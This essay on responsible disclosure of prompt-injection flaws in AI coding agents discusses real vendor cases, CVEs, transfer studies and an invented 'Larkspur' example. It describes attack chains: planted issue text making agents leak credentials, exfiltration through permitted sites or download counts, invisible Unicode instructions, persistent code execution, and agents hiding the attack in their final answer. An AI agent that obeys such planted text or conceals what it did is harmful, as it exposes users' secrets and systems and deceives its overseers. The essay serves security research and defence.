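When Guan published, none of the three companies had assigned a CVE or issued a public advisory. Lyons and The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* both reported this. Guan told Lyons he knew some users had pinned their projects to a vulnerable version, which tells GitHub Actions to keep using it. Without an advisory, those users might never learn they were at risk.

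This criticism applies most strongly to Anthropic and Google, because they distribute software that each project can pin. GitHub runs the Copilot agent itself, so its changes reach every user without anyone having to update. But a maintainer whose credentials leaked would need to replace them whichever agent leaked them. Lyons also points out that an attacker can afterwards restore the pull request's original title and delete the agent's comment, leaving the maintainer with few signs of an attack.

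Most projects were probably not exposed to an attack by a stranger through a pull request. By default, GitHub Actions doesn't give a project's secrets to jobs started by pull requests from forks, which are other people's copies of the project. Guan says some maintainers change this default but doesn't estimate how many. An advisory would have prompted maintainers to check their settings.

Anthropic's documentation warned only some users. A maintainer who installed the tool after November could read that it wasn't hardened, but someone who had installed it in September had no reason to look again. Anthropic gave similarly little notice of a flaw in Claude Code's sandbox. It had already fixed the flaw when Guan reported it in April 2026, so it closed his report as a duplicate of an internal finding. *Even Claude agrees*, a May 2026 news story, quotes an Anthropic spokesperson describing the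 fix as a public code change that "anyone can view". The change is public, but users would have to know about the flaw to look for it.

### The follow-up in August 2026

On 6 August 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reported on research from the Black Hat security conference. A single malicious GitHub issue could again let an attacker steal credentials or run code. All three vendors had released mitigations, and this time there were also CVEs: CVE-2026-54316 for Claude Code and CVE-2026-12537 for Gemini CLI.

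These CVEs cover different mistakes from the ones described in Comment and Control. Their published credits go to others, including the security company Novee, which had reported flaws in both products.

The CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages. The tool normally needs permission to contact a site, but Anthropic had approved all of huggingface.co, where anyone can publish AI models. Planted text could make Claude request files from an attacker's page there without a permission prompt. Hugging Face counts such requests as downloads, so the attacker could have Claude encode a secret in a pattern of requests and then read it from the download figures. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163. GitHub published the CVE record on 23 June. According to GitLab's copy of the advisory, users with automatic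 updates already had the fix, and others needed to update manually.

This flaw received a CVE with a score of only 6.0, while Guan's, which Anthropic rated 9.4, received none. This is probably because Anthropic promises that Claude Code will ask before contacting most sites, and the missing prompt broke that promise, whereas Anthropic says it never designed the review tool to resist hostile pull requests. A CVE is therefore poor evidence that one flaw is more dangerous than another.

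The low score also shows that one CVE may cover only a small part of a larger attack. eSecurity Planet lists code execution and credential theft as the main risks in the Claude Code research and says Anthropic released several patches. The CVE covers only the leak through the web tool, so someone who looked it up would learn about just that part of the attack.

Google published its Gemini CLI advisory on 24 April, nine days after Guan's post. The advisory describes two flaws. When Gemini CLI ran in an automated job, it trusted the project folder without asking, so a malicious settings file could make it run an attacker's code. In a mode that approves actions automatically, it also ignored the user's list of permitted commands, so planted text could make it run commands that weren't on the list. The second flaw is closer to Comment and Control.

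With this update, the tool no longer trusts project folders by default, which can stop existing jobs from loading their settings. Google told maintainers to review each job and decide whether it handles work from strangers, and warned that some jobs might fail silently until maintainers changed their lists of permitted commands. Maintainers needed an advisory because an automatic update could not make those decisions for them.

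Two months later, on 24 June, Google Cloud published the CVE Program's record *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), with the maximum severity score of 10. A security team that tracked only CVE numbers could have missed the flaw until then, although the advisory was already in GitHub's public database. The CVE record describes only the settings-file flaw, so users have to read the advisory to learn about the one that involves prompt injection.

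### IDEsaster

A weakness that many products share can still produce many CVEs. In December 2025, researcher Ari Marzouk published IDEsaster, a collection of more than 30 flaws in over ten AI code editors and extensions. Twenty-four of the flaws had CVEs.

In each attack, planted text misled the model, the agent used one of its tools, and an ordinary editor feature then caused the damage. For example, an agent might edit a settings file that determines which program the editor starts. Editors had such features long before they had AI agents, and the features were reasonably safe while only the user could change the settings.

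Marzouk's results were easier to turn into CVEs than Guan's, probably because they mostly concerned software that people install. Each vendor could name the affected versions and change how its own agent edited files or used the editor's features. But two of Guan's three targets were also installable, and none of the three had a CVE, so the vendors' decisions seem to have mattered too.

Guan calls his work the first public demonstration of a single prompt-injection pattern across three major AI agents. IDEsaster weakens that claim unless "pattern" means something as narrow as an attack through GitHub Actions.

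### Turning a shared weakness into separate reports

Suppose the finder of the Larkspur flaw discovers that two other assistants also have page-preview tools that skip confirmation. If all three vendors use the same preview component, its maintainer should get the main report, and one CVE will probably cover the flaw. If each vendor wrote its own tool, there are three separate flaws, and each vendor needs a complete report.

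The finder has to repeat the test on each product, because vendors may promise different things about user confirmation. In each report, the finder can mention that other products have a similar flaw without naming them. Naming them could show one vendor how to attack a competitor's users, and might break a confidentiality rule.

The finder should then propose the same publication date to all three vendors. If Larkspur's vendor announces a fix early, attackers may try the same trick on the other two tools. Attackers may also learn of the flaw without an announcement, because many vendors develop their tools in public. Anthropic changed the documentation of its review tool in November 2025, four months before GitHub paid for the related Copilot report. Anyone who read the change could have tried a similar attack on other agents.

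A coordinating body can help manage disclosure. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports to vendors and helps them agree on a publication date. A coordinator is most useful when there are too many vendors for one person to handle, when a vendor has no working security contact, or when vendors can't agree. It adds little when a single vendor is already responding, and it can't force a vendor to treat intended behaviour as a flaw.

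Bounty terms can restrict a finder from contacting a coordinator, since a coordinator is a third party. Read literally, Anthropic's bounty policy bars a finder from telling CERT/CC about a flaw without written confirmation, even though Anthropic plans to use an outside coordinator when other vendors don't answer its reports. A finder who expects to need a coordinator should ask the vendor for permission in the first message.

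Adversa thought private disclosure was unsuitable for TrustFall, in which a project approves its own MCP servers, because four tools shared the convention and no single vendor could fix it for all of them. A change to Claude Code would not have protected users of the other three. Anthropic also regarded the behaviour as intended, so Adversa had no fix to wait for.

Adversa's argument supports publishing, but it doesn't show that private reports would be pointless. Each vendor writes its own trust prompt and could change it without the others. A short private notice to all four would have given them a chance to make that change, and their replies might have shown which of them considered the behaviour a mistake. The finder can set a date in that notice, so a vendor that sees nothing to fix can't delay publication.

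### What to do after each kind of response

The right next step depends on the vendor's reply, but the finder can prepare for most outcomes before sending anything.

1. Before the first report, check whether similar products have the flaw and read each vendor's confidentiality terms. If there are many vendors, consider asking CERT/CC to coordinate from the start.

2. In the report, propose a publication date and describe the change that would count as a fix. Ninety days is easy to defend for most flaws. A shorter period makes sense if attackers are already using the flaw or users can protect themselves with a simple setting.

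3. If the vendor accepts the report, ask whether it will assign a CVE, publish an advisory and tell users about anything they must do themselves, such as replacing credentials. Settle this before the vendor closes the report. If it plans no advisory, ask for written permission to publish, and give users the affected versions and the workaround.

4. If the vendor refuses the report, reply with evidence that a specific control failed, as Guan did with GitHub's credential filter. If it still says that the behaviour is intended, ask it to confirm that it doesn't object to publication. It has no fix to prepare, so it has little reason to ask for a long delay. If the vendor objects anyway, check the bounty terms and safe harbour, and get legal advice if necessary, before publishing.

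5. If the vendor doesn't answer, try its other published security contacts and keep a record of each attempt. Anthropic's own limit of 15 days is a reasonable point at which to contact a coordinator, if the vendor's terms allow it. Remind the vendor shortly before the deadline. Bounty terms may still apply to a silent vendor, so the finder should check them again before publishing.

6. If several vendors are involved, keep one date for all of them and give a short extension only to a vendor that is making progress. If one of them reveals the flaw early or attacks begin, tell the others immediately and agree on an earlier date. A single vendor that refuses to take part shouldn't hold up a warning to everyone else's users.

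## What to publish and what to withhold

A finder who is free to publish still has to decide how much detail to include. A write-up of an ordinary bug describes a mistake in code, which most readers would need time and skill to turn into an attack. With a flaw found through prompts, the injected text can be the whole attack. Someone who can't program could change the text to send stolen data to their own address, paste it into an issue, and wait for a developer's assistant to read it.

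An attack may also still work after a fix, because a reworded version can succeed where the original fails, as Fu and colleagues found in Codex. The same attack text may work on products the finder never tested.

### How far an attack text travels

*Your AI, My Shell* (2025) tested 314 attack texts on AI code editors. The researchers hid the texts in files of coding rules, which assistants read as standing instructions, then gave the assistant an ordinary task and recorded the commands it ran. In Cursor's automatic mode, 66.9% to 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. A later summary by the same team, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), reports success rates of 41% to 84% across Cursor and GitHub Copilot, with models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

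These averages cover the whole set of texts, so they don't show that a text that worked in Cursor also worked in Copilot. Assistants are also supposed to obey a rules file, which probably makes this attack easier than one through an issue filed by a stranger. Still, the researchers didn't need a new set of texts for each product.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives more direct evidence. After a public competition to attack 22 models, the organisers reran successful attacks on the other models. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same company often shared weaknesses. One attack, a template in which the attacker only had to fill in the harmful request, worked for 58% of the tested behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

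Those models are now old. In a later competition using newer ones, Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on several model families. They also found 95 successful attacks on Alibaba's Qwen that worked on none of the closed models. Contestants could adapt a trick from one model to another, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are. A finder therefore can't assume either way whether an attack text will work on other models.

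None of these studies measured how often criminals copy published attacks. In the second competition, a few skilled contestants seem to have had a disproportionate influence on the results, which hints that good attack texts are hard to write. If they are, publishing one gives the most help to people who couldn't have written it themselves.

### The case for withholding

The argument for keeping the text private depends on four claims:

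1. The text enables attacks by people who couldn't otherwise carry them out.
2. Users are still exposed when the text appears.
3. Attackers wouldn't soon find the flaw themselves.
4. Defenders can manage without the text.

The first claim is plausible, but copying a text isn't always enough. An attacker still has to get someone's assistant to read it. The contestants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition could read the preceding conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less, so they may need to adapt a text that a finder wrote for one test project.

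The second claim can hold for months after a fix if the product is a desktop program, because some people keep running old versions.

Attackers would often probably find the flaw on their own. Google's Antigravity had been out for only a week when Rehberger described five weaknesses in it on Embrace The Red, and another researcher had already reported one of the leaks. Attackers could have been just as quick. But finding a weakness can be much easier than writing text that exploits it reliably. Rehberger needed several tricks to get the models to download and run a script.

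Whether defenders need the text of the attack prompt depends on what they are defending. A user needs to know which setting to change, and the vendor already has the text from the report. A company that wants to check whether its own configuration stops the attack has a stronger reason to see the text, because it can't learn this from a general warning.

### The case for publishing

Users need warnings because they may never notice an attack. In most of the scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues used, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also concealed it, and attacks succeeded against every model at least some of the time. Agents usually keep a record of their actions, but it can be too long for anyone to check properly. This is a strong reason to publish a warning quickly, but the warning can be effective without including the injected text.

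Defenders also need tests, and publishing the prompt lets anyone run one. But it also lets a vendor block that exact wording and appear to have solved the problem. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a plan for a private leaderboard, partly to stop developers from tuning their models to known attacks and partly to prevent misuse.

A dispute with the vendor is a reason to publish more detail. If the vendor calls the behaviour intended, then to judge who is right, readers need to know which control failed, not just that "the assistant can leak files". They rarely need the attack prompt itself, since an independent expert can repeat the attack privately and confirm the result in public.

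If attackers are already using the flaw, secrecy protects fewer people, and the finder should warn users at once. But publishing the prompt's text could still bring in new attackers.

### Five levels of detail

It helps to decide separately about five kinds of detail, because most reasons for publishing support explaining the flaw, while most reasons for withholding concern the text of the prompt. The invented Larkspur flaw illustrates each kind.

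1. The effect and affected versions: Larkspur 4.2.1 can send a private project file to an outsider without asking. This lets users judge their risk and helps security staff find vulnerable machines. Attackers learn little except that the product is worth studying.

2. Conditions and mitigations: the attack needs a developer to ask Larkspur to work on an outsider's issue, and turning off page previews prevents it. Users and administrators benefit most, but the advice also tells an attacker which tool to look at.

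3. The chain of failures: the outsider's text reaches the model, the model calls the page-preview tool, and the tool contacts a new site without the promised confirmation. Other vendors can check their own tools for the same mistake. A skilled attacker can probably rebuild the attack.

4. A redacted demonstration: a recording or log shows the attack succeeding, with the injected text hidden. This helps readers judge a disputed claim. The finder must also check the rest of the recording, because a model's visible reasoning may repeat the instructions it is following.

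5. The working text: testers can run the attack on their own systems, and attackers can use it immediately.

The table gives defaults for publication. Active attacks or an earlier leak can justify saying more.

| Detail | Before a fix | After a fix | No fix planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect and affected versions | Yes, if users can reduce their risk | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions and mitigations | Yes, if the advice protects users more than it helps attackers | Yes | Yes |
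| Chain of failures | Usually wait, unless it is already public | Yes, once users have had time to update | Yes, after giving the vendor a chance to reconsider |
| Redacted demonstration | Only if the vendor disputes the flaw and users need to know | Yes | Yes, if it helps settle a dispute |
| Working text | No | Only if the fix stops the harmful action whatever the text says, and users have had time to update | Usually no |

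The last column lists the working text as something to withhold even when a vendor refuses to fix the flaw and the finder has no repair to wait for, because the text could stay useful to attackers indefinitely. The refusal makes publishing that text more dangerous, but it strengthens the case for explaining what the product does and telling users how to protect themselves.

Companies need some technical detail to protect themselves even when a vulnerability has no fix. BeyondMachines' *Cybersecurity experts warn of ASCII smuggling prompt injection vulnerability* describes instructions written in Unicode characters that are invisible on screen but readable by a model. Researchers reported the problem in Gemini to Google in September 2025, and Google declined to fix it, calling it social engineering. A company that knows which characters to look for can scan its projects for them, so naming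 the characters is defensible even though it also helps attackers. A report can leave out a complete malicious instruction, since a scanner doesn't need one.

Withholding the text also protects users less when the text is easy to write. In Larkspur's case, someone who knows that page previews skip confirmation may need only a few attempts to write text that works. If the vendor's confidentiality terms allow it, a finder can test this by giving the planned write-up to a trusted colleague who hasn't seen the text. If the colleague reproduces the attack in ten minutes, the finder should be almost as cautious about publishing the chain of failures as about publishing the text.

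### Rehberger on Antigravity

Google released Antigravity on 18 November 2025, and Rehberger published his account of its flaws on 25 November. He had reported some of them to Windsurf in May.

Two of the five weaknesses he described on Embrace The Red were leaks that Antigravity had inherited from Windsurf. The agent could send a file's contents to an attacker through its web-reading tool or an image URL. The other three were that the agent decided by default which commands were safe to run without asking, followed invisible instructions, and never asked for approval before using an MCP tool.

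Rehberger showed screenshots and videos of the attacks and named some of the tools involved, but withheld the payloads "for now". He told users to turn off automatic execution, disable dangerous MCP tools and consider another editor until Google fixed the problems. He kept further issues private until Google fixed them, declined to fix them or ran out of time.

To demonstrate command execution, Rehberger showed Antigravity downloading and running a remote script that opened a calculator. Opening the calculator directly, the usual demonstration, would have proved nothing, because the agent was allowed to run commands it classed as safe. The models often refused to run remote scripts, so the text that overcame their refusal was worth withholding.

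Withholding the payloads for the two inherited leaks probably achieved less, because Rehberger had already published detailed accounts of Windsurf's flaws in August. He quickly reproduced one of the leaks in Antigravity, and an attacker could have tried the same.

Rehberger was right to warn users promptly, even though a week is very little time for a vendor to fix five weaknesses. People were already installing the product, several of the risks depended on settings they could change, and Google had begun to list known issues publicly. His argument that the flaws were old is a little weaker, because a report to Windsurf in May doesn't prove that Google's Antigravity team had seen it. By November, though, anyone at Google could have read his published accounts.

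### PromptArmor and the known-issues list

PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes one attack from start to finish. A developer gives Antigravity a link to an online integration guide where an attacker has hidden instructions in tiny type. Gemini, the model inside Antigravity, collects code and credentials from the developer's project. A default setting should stop Gemini from reading the credentials file, but Gemini prints the file with a terminal command instead. It then tells a second agent, which controls a browser, to open a web address containing the stolen data.

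Antigravity's browser agent had a default list of sites it could visit, which Google had set to include a public service that lets anyone record incoming requests, so the attacker could read the data there. The attack required browser tools to be on, but PromptArmor mentioned, without giving details, three other leaks that didn't need them.

PromptArmor didn't report the attack privately first, because Google had "indicated that they are already aware of data exfiltration risks". Antigravity did warn users about such risks when they first opened it. But a vendor can know that agents leak data without knowing that its own list of permitted sites includes an obvious place to send it. Google could fix the list without making Gemini any better at resisting injected instructions.

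Google's known-issues list doesn't support PromptArmor's reasoning either. *Forced Descent* (2025), by Mindgard, another AI security company, reproduces the list's wording, which explicitly excluded the browser agent. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025) instead summarises the list as covering injection through the browser agent. If Mindgard's copy is accurate, Google had not listed this attack as known. A short private report would have taken PromptArmor little effort and might have got the site removed before the attack became public.

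Once the details were public, PromptArmor couldn't control how far they spread. Willison quoted a condensed version of the injected instructions on 25 November. TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered Antigravity IDE already has some worrying security issues* explained the main steps without quoting them. Willison also suggested giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, a protection that didn't depend on Google.

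### Mindgard's full disclosure

Mindgard also published on 25 November and included the working attack text. It had found that a project's rules could make Antigravity's agent copy a file into a settings folder shared by all projects. Antigravity would then run the attacker's command whenever it started, even after the user uninstalled and reinstalled it. According to Mindgard, this worked under the strictest settings available.

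Mindgard reported the flaw on 19 November. Two days later, Google closed the report as a known issue. Mindgard objected that Google's list of known issues covered data leaks and automatically executed commands, while its attack wrote to a settings file and worked with automatic execution off. Google reopened the report the same day. On 25 November, Mindgard noticed that Google had broadened the list's description of data leaks, but the new wording still didn't cover writing to the settings folder.

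Mindgard had good reason to dispute Google's decision in public. Users had no setting that would protect them, and the change to the list made it harder to see what Google had known at the time of the report. Mindgard could have made this case well with a dated copy of the list, a description of the chain of failures and a redacted recording. Publishing the working text added little, and Google had reopened the report four days earlier, so its first refusal was no longer final.

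Google contacted Mindgard later on 25 November and said it had filed a bug with the product team. Publicity may have helped, but nothing in the exchange suggests that Google needed the text to be public. Google asked about one setting, and Mindgard could have answered that question privately.

Attackers can also combine details from different publications. Mindgard pointed out that a separate method, published by the researcher Adam Swanda, could hide the agent's notifications and make attacks like Mindgard's harder to notice. A finder who considers only their own write-up may underestimate what an attacker can do with it.

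Mindgard also published a short notice, *Google Antigravity IDE Persistent Code Execution* (2025), which gives the effect and a timeline but leaves out the injected text. The notice doesn't tell users which file to delete; that advice appears only in the long post, next to the attack. AVID (2026), a public database of AI flaws, has a similar entry that links to the long post, so its readers can reach the working text in one click.

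### The later record of fixes

In two later cases, publication followed a repair. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a flaw that Pillar Security reported on 7 January 2026. Antigravity's file-search tool passed the agent's search pattern to another program without checking it, so planted text could turn a search into a command. This worked even in Secure Mode, the product's strictest configuration. Google marked the flaw as fixed on 28 February, and Pillar published the working attack text 51 days later, on 20 April.

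That text was much safer to publish than Mindgard's, provided the search tool now rejects such patterns regardless of what the model has read. Users also had seven weeks to update before publication.

In *The Space Race*, Magid and Kupchik (2026) describe a conventional flaw that exposed a user's login token to others on the network. They waited for Google to deploy a fix in January and published in February. Google assigned no CVE. It decided that two of their other findings didn't cross a security boundary, and they published those without a fix.

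Users can't always tell when a vulnerability has been fixed. In March 2026, ndevtk published a way to make Antigravity run a program, even in Secure Mode, by having the agent edit a settings file in the project. According to a reply to Erick_Joseph in the Google developer forum thread *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, a version released on 22 June requires confirmation before the agent touches the folder containing that file in strict mode. This seems to address the attack, but the reply doesn't mention ndevtk's finding.

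Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects Google's announcements, gives few security details for October and November. One entry mentions "11 improvements and 18 fixes" without describing the fixes. It does list a new requirement that the browser agent get approval before downloading a file. The notes don't show whether Google has fixed all five of Rehberger's weaknesses, so a finder who plans to release more detail after a fix should retest first and ask the vendor to confirm which version contains the fix.

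### A public notice for Larkspur

The finder of the Larkspur flaw could publish this invented notice after the vendor has released a fix:

> **Larkspur can send private project files to strangers: update to version 4.3.0 (published 2 February 2027).** If you ask Larkspur to work on an issue written by an outsider, hidden instructions in the issue can make it send that person a private file from your project without asking you first. Larkspur's maker has confirmed the flaw in versions 4.0.0 to 4.2.1. You are at risk if outsiders can open issues in your project and you let Larkspur read them. Install version 4.3.0, which the maker released on 12 January, or turn off page previews in Larkspur's settings if you can't update yet. If an affected version has worked on outsiders' issues, replace any passwords or keys stored in the project. The page-preview tool contacted new websites without the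 confirmation that Larkspur promises, and version 4.3.0 adds that confirmation. In version 4.2.1, Larkspur sent a test file off the computer in 14 of 20 runs. In version 4.3.0, the file never left in 20 runs, and the confirmation appeared whenever Larkspur tried to send it. The reporter didn't test files outside the project. The reporter hasn't published the attack text, but makers of similar assistants can contact the reporter for a private test.

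The notice can explain what went wrong because the new version asks for confirmation regardless of what text the model has read. Before the fix, the finder could leave out that explanation, but the advice to turn off page previews would still point attackers towards the faulty tool. The advice would still be worth including if the vendor needed several more weeks, because users would have no other simple protection.

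### Sharing tests privately

Engineers rerun regression tests after each change to check that old flaws haven't returned. If Windsurf had turned Rehberger's May 2025 reports into regression tests and supplied them along with its code, Google could have caught the inherited leaks before it released Antigravity.

A test of the harness often needs no attack text. For Larkspur, a script that checks whether the page-preview tool requires confirmation is enough. The finder can share the script fairly freely with other vendors once they have had time to fix their own tools, though each will have to adapt it.

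A test of the model needs attack texts because it measures how often the model follows them. Dziemian and colleagues published their test environment without the main set of attacks, and made public only the 95 attacks on Qwen that hadn't worked on any closed model. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI received everything, and each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

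This arrangement lets a company repair its own model without learning how to attack a competitor's. Companies outside the group receive less, but they can ask the organisers to evaluate a model on the full benchmark. An individual finder can do something similar by sending each vendor only the texts that work on its product. The finder needs permission if a bounty's confidentiality terms apply, and should agree with each recipient on who may see the texts.

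It is also sensible to send the vendor several wordings of the prompt and hold a few back. If the new version resists every wording the vendor received but follows the ones held back, the vendor has probably tuned the model to the wordings it was sent. The held-back wordings will also lose their value as models and attacks change. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues hope to run new competitions and update their benchmark every quarter.
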